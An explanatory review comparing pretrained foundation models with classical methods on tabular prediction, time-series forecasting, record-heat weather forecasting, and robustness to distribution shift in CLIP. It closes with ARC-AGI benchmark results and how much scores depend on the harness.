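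*Beyond IID* (2026) tested larger tables. It introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, 22 of which have more than 100,000 training rows. On those 22, TabPFN-3 fell far behind tuned trees and tuned ordinary networks. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, and two of them helped develop TabPFN-3, so the test isn't entirely independent. But they had an interest in TabPFN-3 doing well, which makes this result more believable.

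Both findings can be true because the tests differed. The company's large tables had at most 200 columns, while BeyondArena includes wider tables, text columns, and categories with many possible values. BeyondArena also combined several tuned versions of each older method and included ordinary networks as well as trees. The claim about a million rows may therefore hold for fairly narrow tables without text, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to large tables in general.

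The pretrained networks did well on smaller tables here too. Over all 142 datasets, they were significantly better than everything else on half, equalled the best older method on a further 20%, and clearly lost on 42. Only two of the dataset properties tested significantly predicted a poor rank for the best pretrained network: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from groups absent from the training data, such as patients from a new hospital. Tables with many columns or many-valued categories had looked difficult mainly because they also tended to have many rows.

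Medical data show a similar pattern. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores for TabPFN-3 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On two small datasets, TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost, by 0.842 to 0.828 for diabetes and 0.901 to 0.885 for heart disease, but these differences are within the stated uncertainty. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU, and these differences are well outside the uncertainty.

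Another benchmark, TabBench V2 from the French company NeuralkAI, covers 189 classification tasks with up to 150,000 rows. According to the newsletter article *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the newest pretrained networks win about 83% of the time. As a rule of thumb, NeuralkAI recommends them for tables with fewer than 44,000 rows and less than 15% categorical columns. It recommends boosted trees for smaller tables with many categorical columns and for larger tables with two classes. For large tables with many classes, or with classes of unequal size, it recommends tuned ordinary networks.

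This advice on categories contradicts OmniTabBench, where ordinary networks did best on tables with many categories. The difference may come from the choice of datasets or from tuning, since Jiang and colleagues used standard settings. The number of rows is a more dependable guide, because pretrained networks did better on small tables in all these comparisons. The results differ only on where that advantage ends, which NeuralkAI puts near 44,000 rows and *Beyond IID* puts nearer 100,000.

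TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gap above that point but not closed it. In tests by Prior Labs, it ranked first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned combinations of ordinary networks were still the best on large tables. So when pretrained networks lose, they do not always lose to trees. For a table with a few thousand rows, a pretrained network is now worth trying first if accuracy matters most. With a million rows, it is worth tuning both boosted trees and an ordinary network before relying on a pretrained one.

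### What each method costs

TabPFN shifts most of the computation from training to prediction. Boosted trees can take hours to tune, but each prediction then takes only a few simple tests per tree on an ordinary processor. TabPFN needs no tuning, but it has to compare each new row with the training rows, which is slow without a graphics processor.

Prior Labs measured about 107 seconds for one TabPFN-3 pass over a million training rows on an H100, an expensive data-centre chip. The model averages eight passes by default, which would take about 14 minutes if run one after another, not counting data preparation. That is far less than eight hours of tuning. But above roughly 128,000 rows, the time grows with the square of the number of rows, so doubling the rows quadruples the time.

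The model can store its computations on the training rows and reuse them. With a million rows, each stored pass takes 7 gibibytes of memory, or 56 for all eight. In the company's tests, predictions from a stored pass took 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row in batches of 100. This is fast enough for most purposes, but a bank that checks thousands of card payments per second may still prefer decision trees.

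The amount of training computation saved also depends on the size of the table and the version of the model. *Beyond IID* found that pretrained networks need much less computation to train than their tuned rivals but a lot to run. Two of them, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, took so long on the larger datasets, even without tuning, that the time limit had to be raised from 5 hours to 12.

Trees have practical advantages that accuracy tables leave out. Jiang and colleagues recommend them as a first check on any new dataset because they train quickly. *TabArena* suggests that many practitioners may stay with trees mainly because the software is better written and maintained. Licences also matter, because TabPFN-3's free licence covers only research and internal evaluation, and companies need a separate agreement for any other use.

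Users can reduce the computation needed for predictions by distilling TabPFN into a small network or a set of trees for one table. Prior Labs reports that the distilled model keeps most of the accuracy and makes a prediction in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. A hospital could then use a pretrained network to find the pattern in its patient data and use trees to make the predictions.

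## Do pretrained networks forecast better than statistical and physical models?

A shop's sales records also form a table, but in forecasting the order of the rows matters, and there may be only one short series to learn from. Ten years of monthly sales are just 120 numbers. Statistical methods suit such data because they estimate only a few constants. Simple exponential smoothing, for example, tracks the level ℓ of a series with one constant α between 0 and 1:

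ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1 − α)·ℓₜ₋₁

Here yₜ is the latest value, and the forecast for every later month is ℓₜ. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA, the other standard method, predicts the next value or the next change from a weighted sum of recent values and forecast errors.

### The M competitions

Since 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have compared forecasting methods in public contests called the M competitions. Simple methods did well in the first three, according to INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) tested popular machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the third competition. Traditional statistical methods were more accurate at every forecasting horizon and needed far less computation.

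The fourth competition, M4, used 100,000 series. Pure machine-learning entries again did worse than standard statistical methods, but the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined the two. In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020), exponential smoothing formulas estimate the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately, and a recurrent network trained on many series predicts the rest. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that his forecasts were close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an average of several statistical methods. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries combined mostly statistical methods.

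Training a network on many series at once gives it far more data than training it on one. A single series of 120 monthly values is too short to determine thousands of weights, but 100,000 series contain millions of values, and many of the series share patterns, such as a peak every December. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) names DeepAR among the earlier networks that were no longer fitted to each series separately.

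### Measured break-even points

Time-series foundation models are pretrained on a huge and varied collection of series. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) measured how much data classical methods need to match these models' zero-shot forecasts. Across 30 datasets, they compared six pretrained models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families with four classical methods: exponential smoothing, ARIMA, the boosted-tree program XGBoost, and the seasonal naive method, which repeats the last season's values. They trained the classical methods on 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data.

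They scored forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average |yₜ − ŷₜ| / average |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|

The numerator is the average error of the forecasts ŷ, so a lower score is better. The denominator is the average difference between each training value and the value one season (m steps) earlier.

| Result | Datasets | Training values at break-even | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models led at every training size | 16 | None found | Electricity use, road traffic |
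| A classical method caught up with at most 5% of the data | 6 | 21 to 6,324 | Exchange rates, wind power |
| A classical method caught up with 20% to 100% of the data | 8 | 24 to 22,177 | Tourism, sunspots |

Jerome and Simon had expected classical methods to catch up early on noisy series, where pretraining has little to offer, but most of the six series where this happened were very smooth. An exchange rate, for example, hardly moves from one day to the next, so a forecast that repeats recent values is hard to beat. Jerome and Simon noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so they want to test it on new data.

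They also tried to predict the outcome from four properties of each series, such as its length and the strength of its seasonal pattern. Their classifier was right on 40% of the datasets, while always guessing that pretrained models would dominate was right on 53%. They therefore recommend a trial of classical methods trained on 5% to 10% of the data.

Their exception is a short seasonal series. If there are fewer than 700 training values and the seasonal strength S is at least 0.05, they recommend starting with a pretrained model zero-shot. They define S as

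S = 1 − Var(R) / Var(Y − T)

where Y is the series, T its trend, and R what remains after removing both the trend and the seasonal pattern. S is close to 1 if the same pattern repeats almost exactly and close to 0 if there is none.

Ten datasets met these conditions. With less than 20% of the training data, the classical methods lost on four and had too few values to fit on the other six. With all the training data, they won on four of the ten. On one set of monthly series, ARIMA had an error of 0.60 after training on 49 values, compared with 2.06 for the best pretrained model. The rule is therefore only a starting point, and the comparison needs repeating as data accumulates. Jerome and Simon advise against training the pretrained model further on such short series, which raised its error by up to 52%.

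The break-even points depend on the comparison's setup, which let every model use the earlier history when forecasting, although the classical methods may have trained on little of it. Chronos-Bolt, for instance, could read up to 2,048 past values even in the "2%" comparison. The results therefore apply to a company that has a long history and is deciding how much of it to train on, rather than to a new company with little history.

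Some of the study's design choices also put the classical methods at a disadvantage. Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing on at most the latest 200 training values and allowed seasons of at most 24 steps. Neither method could therefore represent a daily cycle in data recorded every 15 minutes, where a day has 96 steps. Two of the 16 datasets where pretrained models always led are recorded at this interval. On two others, the series were so short that the classical methods could be compared only at the full training size. The study also took the best of six pretrained models on each dataset, so someone who uses a single model family should usually expect classical methods to catch up with less training data.

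### Forecasting series that no model has seen

A pretrained model's training data may also include the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series foundation models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data.

To avoid this problem, they generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes, with histories of 24, 48, 96 or 200 values. They then compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter network that Google released in August 2026. For each of the 36 combinations of process and history length, they divided each method's error over the next 12 steps by the best method's error.

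| Method | Median ratio to the best | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-cycle seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method in 16 of the 36 combinations, and a classical method was the most accurate in the other 20. TimesFM-3's advantage was that it never did very badly. ARIMA did worst with two years of monthly data, because the program that selects its form never selected a seasonal one from two cycles. Exponential smoothing had the same problem, and its error was 3.03 even on data from an exponential smoothing process. TimesFM-3's error on those series was 1.15, about the same as the 1.14 from repeating the previous year. With four or more cycles of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA's error was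 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

These results don't extend to all pretrained models or to long forecasts. Four other pretrained models had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, similar to ARIMA's or worse. Across eight of the nine processes, ARIMA had a smaller worst ratio than TimesFM-3 over steps 25 to 48 (1.41 against 1.80). In the ninth, growth levels off near 200. When the series had already flattened, TimesFM-3 forecast, on average, a decline to 128 by step 48.

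Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had the lowest average error, 0.540 against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Economists might prefer a classical model in such a case because, as Chen and Wang explain, its fixed coefficients let them test whether, say, past interest rates help predict inflation, whereas a transformer recomputes its attention weights for every input.

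Some older methods also remain competitive. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 contest, four of the original entries narrowly beat every pretrained model that Ebrahim and colleagues tried. On a scale where a simple benchmark scores 1 and lower is better, Smyl's hybrid scored 0.848, TimesFM-3 0.862 and ARIMA 0.891. The best entry, at 0.831, used gradient-boosted trees to weight the forecasts of several methods.

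Another way to prevent contamination is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this in June 2026 with eight pretrained models and four classical methods on ten live datasets. The pretrained models mostly ranked higher, but not on every measure. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank on squared error, 3.3 out of 12, but averaged 9.2 on probability forecasts, behind ARIMA's 8.7. Toto, from the software company Datadog, was among the best on probability forecasts but ranked last on squared error. A version of TabPFN adapted to time series ranked ahead of all four classical methods on both measures.

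One month and ten datasets are not enough to establish which pretrained model is best. In four later weekly rankings, four different models came first. But the live results make it unlikely that pretrained models do better only because they have seen the test data.

### Simple patterns and stock prices

A model can score well on average and still fail on very simple tasks. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 kinds of artificial series, including straight lines, waves and exponential growth. All three tended to forecast values too close to the historical average and to underestimate exponential growth.

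The models also made little use of leading indicators, which are second series that reveal the future of the first. The researchers supplied a perfect one:

xₜ = yₜ₊ₖ

The indicator x shows the value the target y will have k steps later, so a forecaster only has to copy it. On random walks, the indicator lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value.

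The same weakness appeared on real data. Two gauges on the Delaware River are about 100 miles apart, and changes in the water level take roughly 14 hours to travel between them. Adding the upstream readings reduced the error of a linear model with 840 parameters from 8.82 to 6.69, and that of Chronos-2 from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 was more accurate than the linear model without these readings and about as accurate with them, but the linear model improved far more when they were added. The M competitions had mostly tested single series without outside information, as *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* points out, so they could not reveal this problem.

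Further training corrected some of these faults. Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on exponential growth alone, and its percentage error on such series fell by more than half. When they trained it on all 28 kinds of series together, the gains were small. They suspect the architecture limits the gains, but longer training might also help.

Stock prices are a different case because they may contain almost no pattern to learn. If traders could reliably predict that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and push the price up at once. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested forecasts of the price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One day ahead, a random walk with drift, which adds a small constant to the last price, had an error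 of 0.79%, compared with 0.80% for the pretrained model TiRex and 0.82% for Chronos-2, also pretrained.

At 252 trading days, TiRex had an error of 8.34%, against 9.74% for the random walk. This is weak evidence that TiRex can predict the market a year ahead, because the price history contains only about 31 forecasting windows of that length and was public long before developers trained these models.

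Pretrained models did far better on Polish electricity use, which follows daily and weekly routines. When forecasting twelve hours ahead, the best three had errors just under 4%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. But Michael and colleagues did not include a method that repeats the same hour from the previous day or week, so some of this gap may come from weak baselines.

### How a network learns to forecast the weather

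Weather forecasting is a harder test for networks, because the competing method has the laws of physics built in. A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells, computes how each cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. The usual benchmark is the IFS, the operational system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces a single high-resolution forecast and an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states that shows how uncertain the outcome is.

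To learn the same task, a network needs many examples of how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so developers train on a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather on a complete grid. ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis covers several decades. To make one, researchers run a physical model a few hours forward and correct its forecast with observations. In simplified form,

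x_new = x_forecast + K·(o − H·x_forecast)

Here x_forecast is the forecast state, o contains the observations, and H converts the state into what the instruments should read. K sets how much weight to give the observations. If the forecast is 20 °C at a station that measures 22 °C and K is 0.5, the reconstructed temperature is 21 °C. Far from any instrument, the reconstruction stays close to the physical forecast.

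Developers then train the network to predict the next state from recent ones. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, gives a single forecast. In simplified form, its training loss is the squared error, averaged over places, heights and quantities such as temperature and wind:

L(w) = average of (f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁; w) − xₜ₊₁)²

To forecast several days ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the network as the next input. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that turns random noise into one possible future state of the weather. Repeating this with different noise produces an ensemble of possible states.

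A learned weather model therefore depends on a physical one for its training data. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note that most learned models also start each forecast from a state produced by a physical system. They also found that learned temperature forecasts may have inherited some errors from physical models, which have trouble with the calm, cold air that forms near the ground at night. The learned models showed a weaker version of the same day-and-night error pattern.

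In most cases, the network replaces only the computation that turns today's weather into a forecast. That computation otherwise needs a supercomputer, but the network does it in minutes on one graphics processor. Some newer networks forecast directly from observations.

### Who forecasts record-breaking weather better?

Learned models now often beat the IFS, ECMWF's physical model, on average scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviews 73 studies and finds that only a handful examined record-breaking events. In the most comprehensive of these tests, learned models mostly beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast when all cases were counted, but the physical model did better on record-breaking events.

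Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared learned and physical weather models worldwide. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports their conclusion that learned models did worse on record heat, cold and wind. It also cites a 2024 study by Olivetti and Messori, in which learned models were slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Together, these findings may mean that networks can forecast unusual weather but not events beyond the range of their training data.

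Wessel and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the training loss. Suppose that tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C and a 70% chance of reaching 36 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average:

0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 36 = 37.8 °C

A network trained on squared error should therefore forecast 37.8 °C and will never predict a record in such a case. A physical simulation produces one possible outcome, so it may predict 42 °C. If it did so at random 30% of the time, its average squared error would be twice the network's (15.1 against 7.6), but it would sometimes predict the record.

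Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days creates a further bias. A forecast of 42 °C every day would look perfect on the days that reached 42 °C, so a fair test must also count false alarms.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) deals with this by turning each model's single forecasts into probabilities, based on how that model's forecasts relate to the actual weather. For example, a model that always forecasts 38 °C before a 41 °C day still provides useful information. On this measure, GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extreme pressure, temperature, wind and rain in most settings. The ranking hardly changed for record-breaking events. However, the method measures a forecast's potential, because the conversion uses outcomes that a forecaster would not have known on the day.

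Wessel and colleagues avoided the conversion by comparing ensembles, which already give probabilities. They tested GenCast and a newer Google model, WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. They also tested the physical ensemble after a standard statistical correction of its average and spread, because most weather services apply a similar one.

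One of their measures is the Brier score, the average of (p − e)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and e is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. For temperature as a whole, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the same kind of error over every possible temperature z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the actual temperature y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The table gives results for forecasts three days ahead, except the share of missed records, which covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

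| | Physical ensemble | Corrected physical ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in CRPS, all temperatures | (baseline) | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Reduction in Brier score, records | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records divided by the number forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

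Both learned models clearly beat the physical ensemble at forecasting record heat. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than all the physical ensemble's forecasts from three and a half days earlier. Weather station measurements confirmed the overall results.

A simple statistical correction closed much of the gap, which suggests that the physical ensemble's main fault was systematic. Its forecasts were too similar to one another and too often too cool. After the correction, it missed records about as rarely as the networks did, but it predicted too many records. The networks still had better Brier scores.

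Forecasting a local record may also require less extrapolation than it seems. England first recorded 40 °C in 2022, but that temperature is ordinary in a Baghdad summer, so global training data include many such days. This might help explain the result, although Wessel and colleagues did not test it.

The earlier study is still relevant, because a single forecast from a network trained on squared error can understate the severity of a coming heatwave. But this is a reason to use a learned ensemble, rather than evidence that networks cannot predict records.

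The evidence from ensembles covers only heat over land in one year. Wessel and colleagues cite case studies in which learned models underestimated the strongest winds in storms. The review of 73 studies reports that learned models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh during a humid heatwave in South Asia in 2023, though none of them predicted surface humidity directly. For record wind and rain, the best evidence for learned models still comes from the converted single forecasts, and comparing ensembles would be a stronger test.

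## Does the advantage hold in conditions the training data did not cover?

A learned weather model that forecasts 40 °C in England may be relying on the many hot days in Baghdad in its training data, so a record temperature for England may not be new to the model. In tests of distribution shift in other fields too, a network may do well on unusual inputs because it generalises further than its rivals, or because its training data already contained similar cases. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the network in new conditions.

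### Measuring robustness to natural shifts

Networks trained on ImageNet make more mistakes on photographs that other people collected than on ImageNet's own test photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out what reduces this drop in accuracy. The conditions included synthetic shifts, in which a program alters existing pictures, for example by blurring them, and natural shifts, in which unaltered pictures come from a different source. Researchers built ImageNetV2, one of the natural test sets, by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs. People do about equally well on both sets, but most ImageNet models are about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2.

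Accuracy on the new pictures is a poor measure of robustness, because a better model usually does better on every test set. Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy x usually reach. The researchers found it by converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)) and fitting a straight line to the results of 78 standard models. They call ρ the effective robustness.

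Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with those standard scores usually get 70% and 80% on the shifted test, A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −4. B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a model's accuracy on that test. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

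The collection included 86 models whose developers had tried to make them robust, but most of these gained no robustness to natural shifts. Robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it helped only slightly on most natural shifts. The best model trained this way lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from its standard accuracy. Another network, trained on 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, had no effective robustness. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data would probably need new algorithms.

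### CLIP's results

A much larger gain came the next year from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector. Training makes the two vectors similar if the picture and text belong together and dissimilar if they don't. To classify a picture zero-shot, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest match.

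*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports tests of CLIP models on seven natural shifts from ImageNet. The models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. One model matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-101, an ordinary convolutional network, but was much more accurate on the shifted sets.

CLIP's developers then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled pictures. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets. Among those sets, accuracy rose noticeably on ImageNetV2, whose pictures closely resemble ImageNet's, but fell by 4.7 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other artistic depictions of objects.

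CLIP also did poorly on MNIST, a very easy test of recognising handwritten digits. It got only 88% right, fewer than logistic regression applied directly to the pixels. The developers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no pictures that looked like MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of brittle generalisation and instead tries to avoid it by relying on what they called a naive assumption, that "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

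### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated five possible causes of its robustness.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| More training pictures | Earlier experiments with random subsets of ImageNet | None |
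| Captions instead of category labels | Training on the same 463,622 ImageNet pictures with either | None on most shifts |
| The wording of the sentences used to classify | Over a hundred variations | None beyond what lower accuracy explains |
| Training by matching pairs | Several methods of this type, trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| The source of the pictures | Training on 15 million pictures from the photo site Flickr instead of ImageNet | Clear improvement |

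To compare training on captions with training on labels, Fang and colleagues recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had given to ImageNet pictures. They then trained both ways on the same images, so any difference in the results had to come from the text.

For the last row, they also trained a network that made almost no use of language. It first learned features from the Flickr pictures alone. The researchers then labeled every picture whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, and trained the network further on those pictures. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had about the same effective robustness. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use varied pictures that nobody has sorted into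 categories.

Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity of the training pictures. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the source of the pictures matters than that their diversity is the reason. A diverse collection might teach a network more general features, or it might just contain pictures like those in the tests.

### Generalising further or having seen more

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports an experiment in which new CLIP models were trained without the pictures that most resembled the test pictures. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models, which suggested that CLIP does generalise further.

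But deleting near-copies of a test sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that the pruned collection still contained at least 11 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They therefore built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to assemble a training set of 57 million pictures, almost all of them photographs. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, because some test sets meant to contain only renditions included photographs.

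The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on 57 million pictures each.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. Most of its apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings therefore came from training on drawings. The drop was about as large with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist with larger training sets.

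Some generalisation did occur. A score of 17.8% is well above guessing, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on the random web sample also worked well, although only about 8% to 14% of it was clear renditions. A network can apparently perform well when a small share of its training data covers a condition, but it does much worse when none of the data does.

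Training a network on each source of variation separately does not always prepare it for new combinations of them. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this. For example, a network might train on photographs of dogs and sketches of chairs, then have to recognize a sketch of a dog. Adding sketches of some objects to the training data did not always help with sketches of others. It helped more when the sketches showed many kinds of object and the rest of the data included many other styles.

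CLIP's advantage also held mainly under natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models in the other conditions it tested.

It is now hard to tell which test pictures are new to current vision-language models. *OODBench* (2026) notes that these models train on such broad collections that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is ill-defined. Even very rare objects may not be new to a model, since the web contains pictures of many rare things.

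CLIP's developers also asked five people to name the breeds of cats and dogs in photographs. The people averaged 54% without examples and 76% after seeing one example of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples, but across the developers' test datasets, its accuracy tended to drop when they replaced written descriptions of the categories with a few example pictures. CLIP had wider experience than the people but learned much less from a single new case. To test that kind of learning, researchers need tasks that nobody has published.

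### Puzzles designed to be new

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1, is a 2019 collection of such tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red, and then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private.

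Hand-built methods won at first. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams used program search and solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. People had written a library of basic operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, and the program tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of steps, because 100 operations can form 10,000 sequences of two steps but 100 million sequences of four. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024.

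Making pretrained language models larger was not enough to solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that even the models of March 2026 did poorly when they had to answer without further training or reasoning on the puzzle. Scores rose when developers let the systems train or reason more on each puzzle after pretraining.

One way to do this is test-time training, in which a program adjusts the network's weights to each puzzle by taking some gradient steps on that puzzle's examples before the network answers. This technique reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in 2024. The next year's contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each. The winning team, from NVIDIA, scored 24% with a 4-billion-parameter model, using artificial puzzles and test-time training.

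The other way is test-time reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 models first showed on ARC-AGI-1. The model writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. It can propose a rule, check it against the examples, reject it and try another. The model builds these rules by combining ideas it learned in pretraining, so it can find a correct rule that it has not seen before.

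High scores on these puzzles soon became ambiguous, as CLIP's were, because models may have trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the possible rules. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model still used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta.

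### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, including undo. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked that the games differed, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of separate programs for each.

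The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level at release:

score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

The reference was the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that took 100 actions where that person took 10 would score 1% for the level. A very low score can therefore mean that a model failed or that it took many unnecessary actions before it succeeded.

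When the benchmark appeared, people could solve every game. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.

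ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for long conversations to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material. The table shows how the scores depended on the harness and the amount of reasoning allowed.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
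| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

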